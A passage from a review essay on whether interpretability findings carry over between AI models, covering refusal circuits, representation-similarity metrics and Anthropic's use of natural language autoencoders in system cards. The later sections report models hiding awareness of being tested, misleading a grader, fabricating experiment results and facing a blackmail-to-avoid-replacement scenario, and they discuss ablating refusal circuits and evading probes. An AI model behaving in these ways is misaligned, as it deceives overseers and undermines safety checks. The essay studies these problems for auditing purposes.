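|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads had an accuracy of about 0.01 or less, so the original circuit was clearly still relevant. Its faithfulness was 0.88 or 0.89, but it explained less than half of the improvement from arithmetic training, which raised the full model's accuracy by 0.16 and the circuit's by only 0.06 to 0.07. When the researchers ran a new search on the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original heads. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

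To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of individual groups of heads from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B. Copying those of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The outputs could be copied directly because the models share coordinates. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, but the evidence covers only one task and the descendants of one base model.

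Later studies of instruction tuning give similar results. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined what models do when a passage contradicts what they learned in pretraining. Instruction tuning kept the same circuit and slightly shifted the weight of its heads towards the model's own memory. The paper infers that tools that steer or prune particular heads in a base model should also work on its instruction-tuned version. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked for heads that make models follow a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. In each base model, the strongest of these heads already ranked first or second for attention to the hinted answer within its range of layers. This is weaker evidence, because a head can attend to a hint without acting on it, and the researchers did not patch single heads in the base models.

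### Whether training builds a new way to refuse

The evidence on refusal, the behavior that matters most to a safety auditor, is more mixed. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They then patched layers, MLPs and the highest-ranked attention heads using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

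In Llama, the strongest component after ordinary fine-tuning was head 25 of layer 30. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which promotes refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many MLPs. Head 25 worked against refusal in all three versions, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. In Qwen, MLPs dominated whatever the training method, so an intervention aimed at one attention head would have no good target. After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 strongly opposed refusal in Qwen, whereas it promoted refusal in Llama.

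Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning installs a "qualitatively distinct" pathway. This is a narrower claim than saying that post-training creates refusal from nothing. Their patching results compare the three trained versions only with each other, so a weaker form of the pathway could already exist in the base model. Some of the component rankings were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the correlation between rankings was 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO.

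Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism that already exists after pretraining. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on identical text, at the same token. In all six pairs, the MLPs pushed the activations more strongly towards refusal after instruction tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on simple copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one of them. The components that produced refusals were the ones that had mattered most after pretraining.

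*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for refusal circuits directly in base models. Base models refuse some harmful requests. In one test set, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them and Mistral-7B refused 16%. The researchers froze each model and trained an on-off switch for every MLP neuron (defined as each row of an MLP's weight matrices), so that the neurons left on would refuse by themselves and the rest of the model would comply. Fewer than 1% of neurons stayed on, and they refused every harmful request in the test set. This is weak evidence, because the training objective had no term for answering harmless requests and the small circuit may refuse everything. Removing the circuit from the full model is a better test. This raised the share of requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 33–48% to 88–91%, while removing as many random neurons had a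 much smaller effect.

Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit through safety training of Llama-3-8B. The overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% early in training to 78% after 20 checkpoints. Each search started from the previous circuit, which builds in some similarity. When they ran independent searches at a single checkpoint, the circuits had an average overlap of 26%, so two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. Several different circuits in one model could produce refusals. Finding a different refusal circuit after further training is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism unless researchers repeat the search on the unchanged model.

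### Models with 70 billion parameters

Most of these circuits come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Tom Lieberum and others, was an early attempt at a larger scale, on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model, after identifying the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds the matching letter. The standard techniques, including activation patching, still worked and revealed a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter.

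The explanation of those components held up less well. On normal questions, the heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item", but this accounted for only part of their behaviour when the researchers randomised the answer labels.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) compared how a model's earlier "yes" or "no" influences its later answers, across models of many sizes. The researchers ranked the attention heads by attribution, copied the outputs of the top ten from a conversation with a "yes" into one with a "no", and measured how much of the influence this transferred.

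| Models | Share of the influence carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Three smallest instruction-tuned models | 1.06–1.44 |
| 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.41–0.79 |
| 70 to 72 billion parameters | 0.28–0.40 |

Shares above 1 are possible because, in the small models, the remaining heads push the other way. Ten random heads carried at most 0.10 of the effect in any model. The decline fits the larger circuits that Tigges and his colleagues found in larger Pythia models, and extends the trend well beyond 2.8 billion parameters. Ten heads are also a much smaller share of a large model. In a typical model with 70 billion parameters, they are about 0.2% of roughly 5,000 heads, but they still carried around a third of the effect. Someone who used a small model's ten-head circuit as a guide to a large one would know what kind of head to look for but would miss most of the heads involved.

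### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Researchers who compare circuits assume that a circuit describes how a model does one particular task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including the name task, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

They first tested whether a model uses the same circuit for different examples of a task. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's common circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They measured reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that the common circuit covers. They scored components with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, and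 repeated the analysis for single MLP neurons.

They then set one task's common circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy that task and the others lost. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit. If addition lost 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's, the gap would be 2 points, and we would learn almost nothing about addition in particular from its circuit.

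| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but barely task-specific, while circuits of neurons were task-specific but barely consistent. Removing the component circuits usually did more harm than removing random components of the same types, so they were important, but they were important for every task. This can happen when circuits consist mostly of MLPs, because a model has few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs, and each example's circuit contains about 23 components. In EAP-IG circuits for the Gemma models, over 90% of the components were MLPs, so the circuits for any two tasks had to share most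 of their components.

The choice of method affected which circuits were found more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. An auditor who uses a different method on each of two models and finds different circuits has learned very little about the models, because the methods alone could explain the difference.

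Li and Subramani also tracked reuse through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This does not contradict the stable algorithm that Tigges and his colleagues found in Pythia, because they compared checkpoints, while reuse is measured across examples at a single checkpoint. The decline is also hard to interpret because OLMo-2-1B performed close to chance on these tasks for most of its training.

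These results weaken circuit overlap as evidence that two models share a mechanism. The entity-tracking study is less vulnerable to this problem because its circuit consists only of attention heads and the researchers tested what each group of heads did. However, the study compared the circuit with random heads, and a circuit for an unrelated task would have been a stricter comparison.

### Attribution graphs from two random seeds

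Circuits can also use SAE features as their units. On Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found these circuits about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. They also depend on the SAE, and retraining it on the same model with a different seed gives a partly different set of features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Karl Li, 2026) measured how much of the circuit changes when the SAE is retrained this way.

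An attribution graph connects the features of an SAE at one layer with those of an SAE at the next. The weight of a connection is the rate at which the later feature's encoder score changes with the earlier feature's strength. In matrix form,

W = EJD

where D is the earlier SAE's decoder, E is the later SAE's encoder, and J contains the derivatives of the model's own layer between them. J is the same for every SAE trained on the model, while E and D change with the seed. Suppose every decoder column from seed A is a combination of columns from seed B, so that D_A = D_B M, and every encoder row is likewise a combination, so that E_A = N E_B. Then

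W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M

and either graph can be worked out exactly from the other, even if no two features match one to one. For example, a feature in A might equal 0.8 times one feature in B plus 0.6 times another. If those two have connections of weight 2 and 4 to some later feature, the connection in A has weight 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.0. Matching the feature in A with the first one alone recovers only 1.6.

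Li trained SAEs with six seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and tried to reconstruct each seed's graph from every other's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than a graph with no connections. Matching single features scored 0.22, and using sparse combinations of features scored 0.57. Only 20% of decoder columns had a good match in a single column of the other seed's decoder.

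A single graph is therefore a poor basis for naming individual parts of a model's mechanism. A connection from "feature 812" to "feature 4,410" will usually have no counterpart in a graph of the same model from another seed. Groups of features are more dependable, but sparse combinations still left 43% of the graph's squared weight unexplained.

Published graphs normally show only the features active on a given input, which adds to the disagreement. Li's SAEs keep the 32 strongest features. For the features active in one seed, combinations of the other seed's features recovered 0.85 of the graph when the other seed kept all its features, but 0.47 when it kept only its active ones. Most of the loss came from features just below the cut-off. Restoring the tenth of inactive features nearest the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%.

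The cut-off also causes errors within a single graph. In public SAEs for Pythia, switching off one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, and a standard graph cannot predict this because it keeps the original set. Li's corrected version, which reselects the strongest features after the predicted change, lowered the median error on one pair of layers from 0.739 to 0.121. But when he put the predicted strengths back into the model, the corrected version was worse at predicting how the intervention would change the choice between two verb forms. Its error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

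These experiments cover very small models, and the comparison of seeds uses a single pair of layers. At this scale, testing a connection directly is faster than improving the prediction. On a high-end graphics processor, recomputing the layer for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, while the corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

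## Whether models converge on the same representations

Most of the successful and failed transfers so far involve a few pairs or families of models. Whether a tool will work on a model it hasn't been tested on depends on how similar the internal representations of separately trained models are, and on whether they become more similar as models improve.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

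Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, architectures and training data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

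Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect models to converge on the same representations. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so models that do many tasks have fewer left. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and this preference strengthens as they grow, which should keep large models from settling on unusual ones.

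They also proved convergence in an idealised world made of separate events, where each image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. Certain models learn by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. In this world, the dot product of such a model's vectors for events a and b ends up, apart from a constant, at

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two events occur together. If each has a probability of 1% and they occur together 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is 2.3. The value is the same whether the model sees images or sentences. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a rotation would convert any probe or steering vector from one model to the other.

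As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, real images and captions do not correspond one to one, so the evidence for convergence has to come from trained models. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had representations more similar to each other than those that did badly. They then gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its grouping of the captions resembled the vision models' grouping of the images. The highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

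### Two ways to measure similarity

That score is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers find the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculate the share that appears in both lists. With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means the two models have an average of 1.6 out of 10 neighbours in common.

The other common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each input, and Y the other model's, both after subtracting the average of each column. Then

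CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the same as listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model and taking the cosine between the two lists. CKA is 1 when one model's activations are a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other's, and the two widths can differ.

The measures can disagree completely. Suppose two models each place six questions along a single line:

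| Questions about | Positions in model A | Positions in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 |
| Medicines | 10 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Cooking | 20 and 21 | 20 and 21 |

Every question has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.25, because with a single coordinate it equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. Both models group the same questions together but arrange the groups differently.

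### Comparing scores with shuffled data

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated activations would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models get higher scores partly by chance. Wider models have a higher chance level for CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA after random pairing as √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and p₁ and p₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which each model's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.05 if both models spread over 50 dimensions and 0.29 if both spread over 300. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with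 every layer of the other and report the highest score, so more layers give more chances of a high one.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data. They paired the captions with random images, recomputed all the layer comparisons and recorded the highest score. After many shuffles, they chose a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or set it to 0 if s was below τ.

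Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to nearby points showed no agreement after calibration, so the models shared neighbours but not the distances to them. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

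The calibration removes less of the original evidence than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

### Neighbours in larger test sets

The neighbour result depends on the size of the test set. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with much larger test sets. The overlap for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, there may be only one other car near an image of a car, so both models pick it. In a large set, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the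 test set, the overlap stayed stable as the set grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

The trend with capability also weakened when Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 examples. Recent models did not follow the older models' trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

People mostly move interpretability tools between language models, which agree with each other much more than they agree with vision models. Pairs of models that read the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large sets. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models captions for images of the same kind of object and ranked the captions by similarity. The models' rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. As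 the test set grew 64-fold, the overlap between copies hardly changed, while the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90%.

These results are encouraging for transferring tools between models, but they concern descriptions of images. Two models may represent the same captions of dogs as similar and still differ in how they represent a lie.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

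*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local-versus-global contrast mixes up two questions. Neighbour overlap measures which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This share rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, even after calibration.

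They then made both measures stricter by weighting each shared link by exp(−m/t), where m is the difference between the logarithms of its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and t is a tolerance. The table shows how much of the original score remained and the weight a link would get if its two lengths differed by 10%.

| Tolerance t | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining | Weight for a 10% difference |
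|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5% | below 0.1% |

You and colleagues conclude that models converge much more on the relations between inputs than on the distances between them. The strictest settings overstate the disagreement, because the figures are roughly what we would expect if most shared links differed in length by 10 to 20%. Differences of that size could still matter a good deal, since distances between activations often vary little in high-dimensional spaces.

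Shi and colleagues questioned both sides. About 88% of the links that the models' spanning trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, and a spanning tree always contains those links. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global agreement beyond neighbour overlap, though the remaining links also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models.

They also found that calibration can create the result it is meant to test. For example, if a small model has a raw CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05, and a large one has 0.45 with a threshold of 0.29, the calibrated scores are 0.26 and 0.23, so the small model now scores higher. When researchers calibrate the highest score across layers, the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and it may not be the layer with the best real match. The table shows the correlation between CKA and language-model size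 in four families.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

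Neighbour overlap can also be fragile. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activation values before comparing models. Without this step, the trend in neighbour overlap at the middle of the BLOOMZ models went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. A few extreme coordinates can evidently determine whether larger models look more alike.

### Untrained models look more alike than trained ones

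Calibration by shuffling cannot show whether two models learned the same thing. Shuffling breaks the pairing between the two models' activations on each input, but two models given the same text may have similar activations simply because the text is the same.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this using language models with random weights. They studied 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters with untrained models, using the activation at the last token of each problem.

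| Comparison | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Trained, problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Trained, problems that at least 10 of 14 solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Trained, layers before the decision | 0.875 | – |
| Trained, layers after the decision | 0.274 | – |

Training made the models less alike on both measures, probably because even an untrained transformer mixes the tokens of its input, so problems that share words get similar activations whatever the weights are. A CKA of 0.8 between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same concepts.

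Usama and Chang say that their results limit the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. The hypothesis predicts that trained models become more alike as they improve, so similarity could still start high, fall early in training, and rise again later. Shared text also cannot explain why a language model's representations of captions resemble those of a vision model given only the images.

The rest of the table supports their second claim, that models represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. They placed the "decision" at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity was high before this layer and low after it. It was also higher on problems that most models failed, except in maths, where it was higher on those that most models solved.

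This evidence supports the claim only indirectly. CKA measured after the decision still compares activations, not reasoning steps. Late layers prepare the next token, and these models split text into tokens differently, so their late activations may differ for that reason. CKA can also be lower when two models do the same computation, if their activations are related by a linear map that isn't a rotation. The scores are also uncalibrated and hard to compare with one another. The trained models score 0.612 on all problems but at least 0.830 on the easy and hard groups separately, perhaps because the chance level of CKA rises when there are fewer inputs.

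Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, and it was right 66% of the time on other models. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. They interpret this to mean that the models share the information but do not use it. But always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information to remove.

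They conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over between architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. Laubrock's comparison of base and fine-tuned models is consistent with this, since probes transferred better over the text than at the token where the answer forms.

### What each version would mean for tools

If models converged on the same overall geometry, researchers could fit one map between two models and use it to convert many tools. With one of ten models as a common reference, nine maps would link them all, and a new release would need only one more. The partial success of linear maps between model families is consistent with a weaker form of convergence, in which models share much but not all of their geometry.

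CKA is a poor guide to whether a linear map can convert probes between two models. If one model's activations spread equally along two coordinates, and a second model triples one coordinate and halves the other, their CKA is 0.73, yet a linear map converts every probe exactly.

A high score can also mislead. Suppose two models share a coordinate with a variance of 100, and each also has a coordinate with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. Their CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²) = 0.9999. A linear map between them would explain 99% of the variance but lose the small coordinate. If that coordinate tracks deception, the map would be useless to an auditor looking for deception.

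If models converged only on which inputs are neighbours, linear maps could fail badly. In the six-question example, a probe on model A can flag questions about poisons by checking whether their position is below 5. In model B, these questions lie between the other two groups, so no single threshold separates them. A detector that gives each question the label of its nearest known example works on both models.

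If models converge only on which inputs are neighbours, that would favour tools that describe an input by its similarity to a shared set of anchors, as in the method of Moschella and colleagues. The support is only partial, because that method uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites the method as a reason to measure neighbour overlap. That inference is sound, since consistent distances imply shared neighbours, but the converse is not guaranteed, and the results of You and colleagues suggest that distances agree only roughly. A detector that uses only which anchors are nearest would be safer than one that uses exact similarities, though it would discard some information.

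### Which features are likely to be shared

Bangachev and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of a few attributes of the input, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but each model has its own vectors and strengths for them. Under this account, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every good model, though the exact distances differ. To test this, they trained SAEs on a range of models and found that SAE features often matched across models better than raw activations did.

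In the same study, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is how often a word occurs, as expected if it came from limited data. By this rule, the models disagree ten times as much on a word that is 100 times rarer. The steering vectors for Greek and Czech transferred worse than those for German and Spanish, which fits the same pattern. Features for rare dangerous knowledge might therefore transfer worse than features for everyday topics, but this experiment covered only common English words.

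Some of the features that matter most to an auditor, such as those for a hidden goal, a trigger planted in the training data or a habit of censoring one subject, come from how a developer trained one particular model, so there is no reason to expect other models to share them. The argument for convergence is that all models learn about the same world, but more data about the world would not lead a second model to develop these features. The features that crosscoders assigned to only one model, such as Qwen's for party positions, are possible examples. A map fitted on ordinary text would have learned little about such a feature, and an auditor who searched only for features known from other models would not find it.

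### Shared blind spots

Convergence would also make the tools fail on the same inputs across models. Suppose a probe for harmful requests misses 10% of them on each of five models. If the misses were independent, one request in 100,000 would get past all five probes. If all five models represented requests in the same way and the probes made the same mistakes, one in ten would. Good results on five similar models would then be closer in evidential value to one independent result than to five. Someone with access to an open model could also search for wordings that its probe misses and use them against a closed model.

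Huh and colleagues expect models to hallucinate less as they grow, because their representations should converge toward an accurate picture of reality. Usama and Chang warn that similarity may reflect shared failures instead of shared truth. They found that pairs of models had more similar representations on problems both got wrong (CKA of 0.959) than on problems both got right (0.897).

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that similarity measures of this kind cannot solve the disjunction problem, which is how to decide whether an internal state stands for one thing or for a mixture of things that trigger it. For example, a feature might fire both on requests for help with violence and on violent fiction. If two models have this feature, their measured similarity will be high whether the feature stands for harm or for violent language in general.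 If a third model has the same mixed feature, testing on that model would not reveal the mixture either. To find out, researchers need prompts that separate the two meanings, or a detector that relies on something other than activations.

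## Interpretability evidence in successive frontier releases

Developers of the largest models have to decide with every release which interpretability evidence still applies, and releases now come quickly. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its pre-release tests, with each model. It published cards for at least four models between late May and the start of September 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a check that takes three months to build would be out of date before it was finished.

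### What Anthropic used from one model to the next

Much of Anthropic's interpretability work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. In 2025, Anthropic tracked this awareness by comparing stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

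Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often a model mentions being tested. But in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Some of the evidence came from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

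| Model | Tools | A finding that rested on them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | SAE features, attribution graphs, activation oracles, NLAs | It represented some scenarios as tests without writing so |
| Mythos Preview | SAE features, NLAs | In training, it represented a false statement in its code as a way to mislead a grader |
| Mythos 5 | Interpretability analyses | It represented reckless actions as wrong while carrying them out |
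| Mythos 5.1 | An NLA in the hands of an investigating model | Ten patterns of hidden reasoning, none of them judged a sign of significant misalignment |

Anthropic kept its methods from one release to the next but rebuilt the tools. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, the SAE for that model was built from a layer about two thirds of the way through a snapshot taken during post-training. The SAE's features had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes how Anthropic used such features to scan samples of the model's training transcripts for deception, evaluation awareness and cheating on tasks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness, so the results do not form a consistent series across models.

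Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the procedure in the most detail. Anthropic started with transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude model read each transcript and used an NLA to look for places where the studied model's activations differed from its written output. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

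In one conversation, the model could not run code but reported that a new strategy for a game "wins decisively" in its test runs. The NLA's text at those words described an experiment that the model had never run. This is good evidence for the tool because the transcript independently shows that no experiment took place. In another conversation, the model supported a lonely user over many simulated months and behaved well throughout. The NLA's text repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, but nobody can check that description.

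The procedure starts from flagged transcripts, so it would probably miss a flaw that never shows in behaviour. All the activations came from an early snapshot, and in that part of the card Anthropic does not say which version the NLA was trained on. Applying the findings to the released model therefore assumes that later training changed little of importance. Reinforcement learning can shift activations enough to weaken a probe, as it did on Olmo, so running both snapshots on the same text would be a useful check.

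Anthropic draws modest conclusions. It found the patterns consistent with those in earlier models, so the comparison is part of the evidence. The procedure does not estimate the probability that the model has a hidden goal, so Anthropic is relying on the weak hope for such tools rather than the strong one.

### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers fine-tune, usually with LoRA, to take activations as part of its input. During training, researchers insert activations from some text into the oracle's prompt, ask a question about them, and reward the right answer. An auditor can then ask the oracle other questions, such as whether the model is hiding a word. Training requires questions with known answers, so the oracle has to generalise from these to questions whose answers the auditor doesn't know.

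An NLA needs no such questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a text z about it. The activation reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations, each rescaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: for each activation it writes several texts, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A further penalty stops its writing from drifting too far from normal language.

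This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Copies of the model at first wrote nonsense about activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both parts on short summaries of the text that led up to each activation. This step alone left 0.6 to 0.7 of the variance unexplained, and the full training reduced this to 0.2 to 0.4. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction, so the verbalizer's wording does not seem to contain a private code.

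The texts contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's text named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this only for claims about the input text, which can be checked directly. They recommend treating the tool as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

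An NLA's readings can sometimes be checked against independent evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA's texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Anthropic then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. These faulty examples confirmed that the NLA's reading was broadly right.

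Evaluation awareness cannot be confirmed this way, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, for example by making a test scenario more realistic, and found that the NLA's readings moved accordingly. This shows that the readings respond to something related to suspicion, but not how often they are right on a given transcript.

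The false alarm rate also depends on the rule for flagging a transcript. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as aware if the text for any one token suggested it was. If each text had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts; at 1%, it would flag 39%. On 50 ordinary coding sessions, the rule flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Someone who rebuilds the NLA for a new model would have to measure the false alarm rate again, since a small increase per token becomes a large one per transcript.

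Anthropic trained a separate NLA for each of three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All three NLAs used the same training data and a layer two thirds of the way through the model, but their training settings and budgets differed, so only part of the method carried over. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two throughout training, yet its texts did best on four of the five tests of how informative they were. As with SAEs, reconstruction accuracy is a poor way to compare NLAs across models.

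### When training on the new model makes the reader worse

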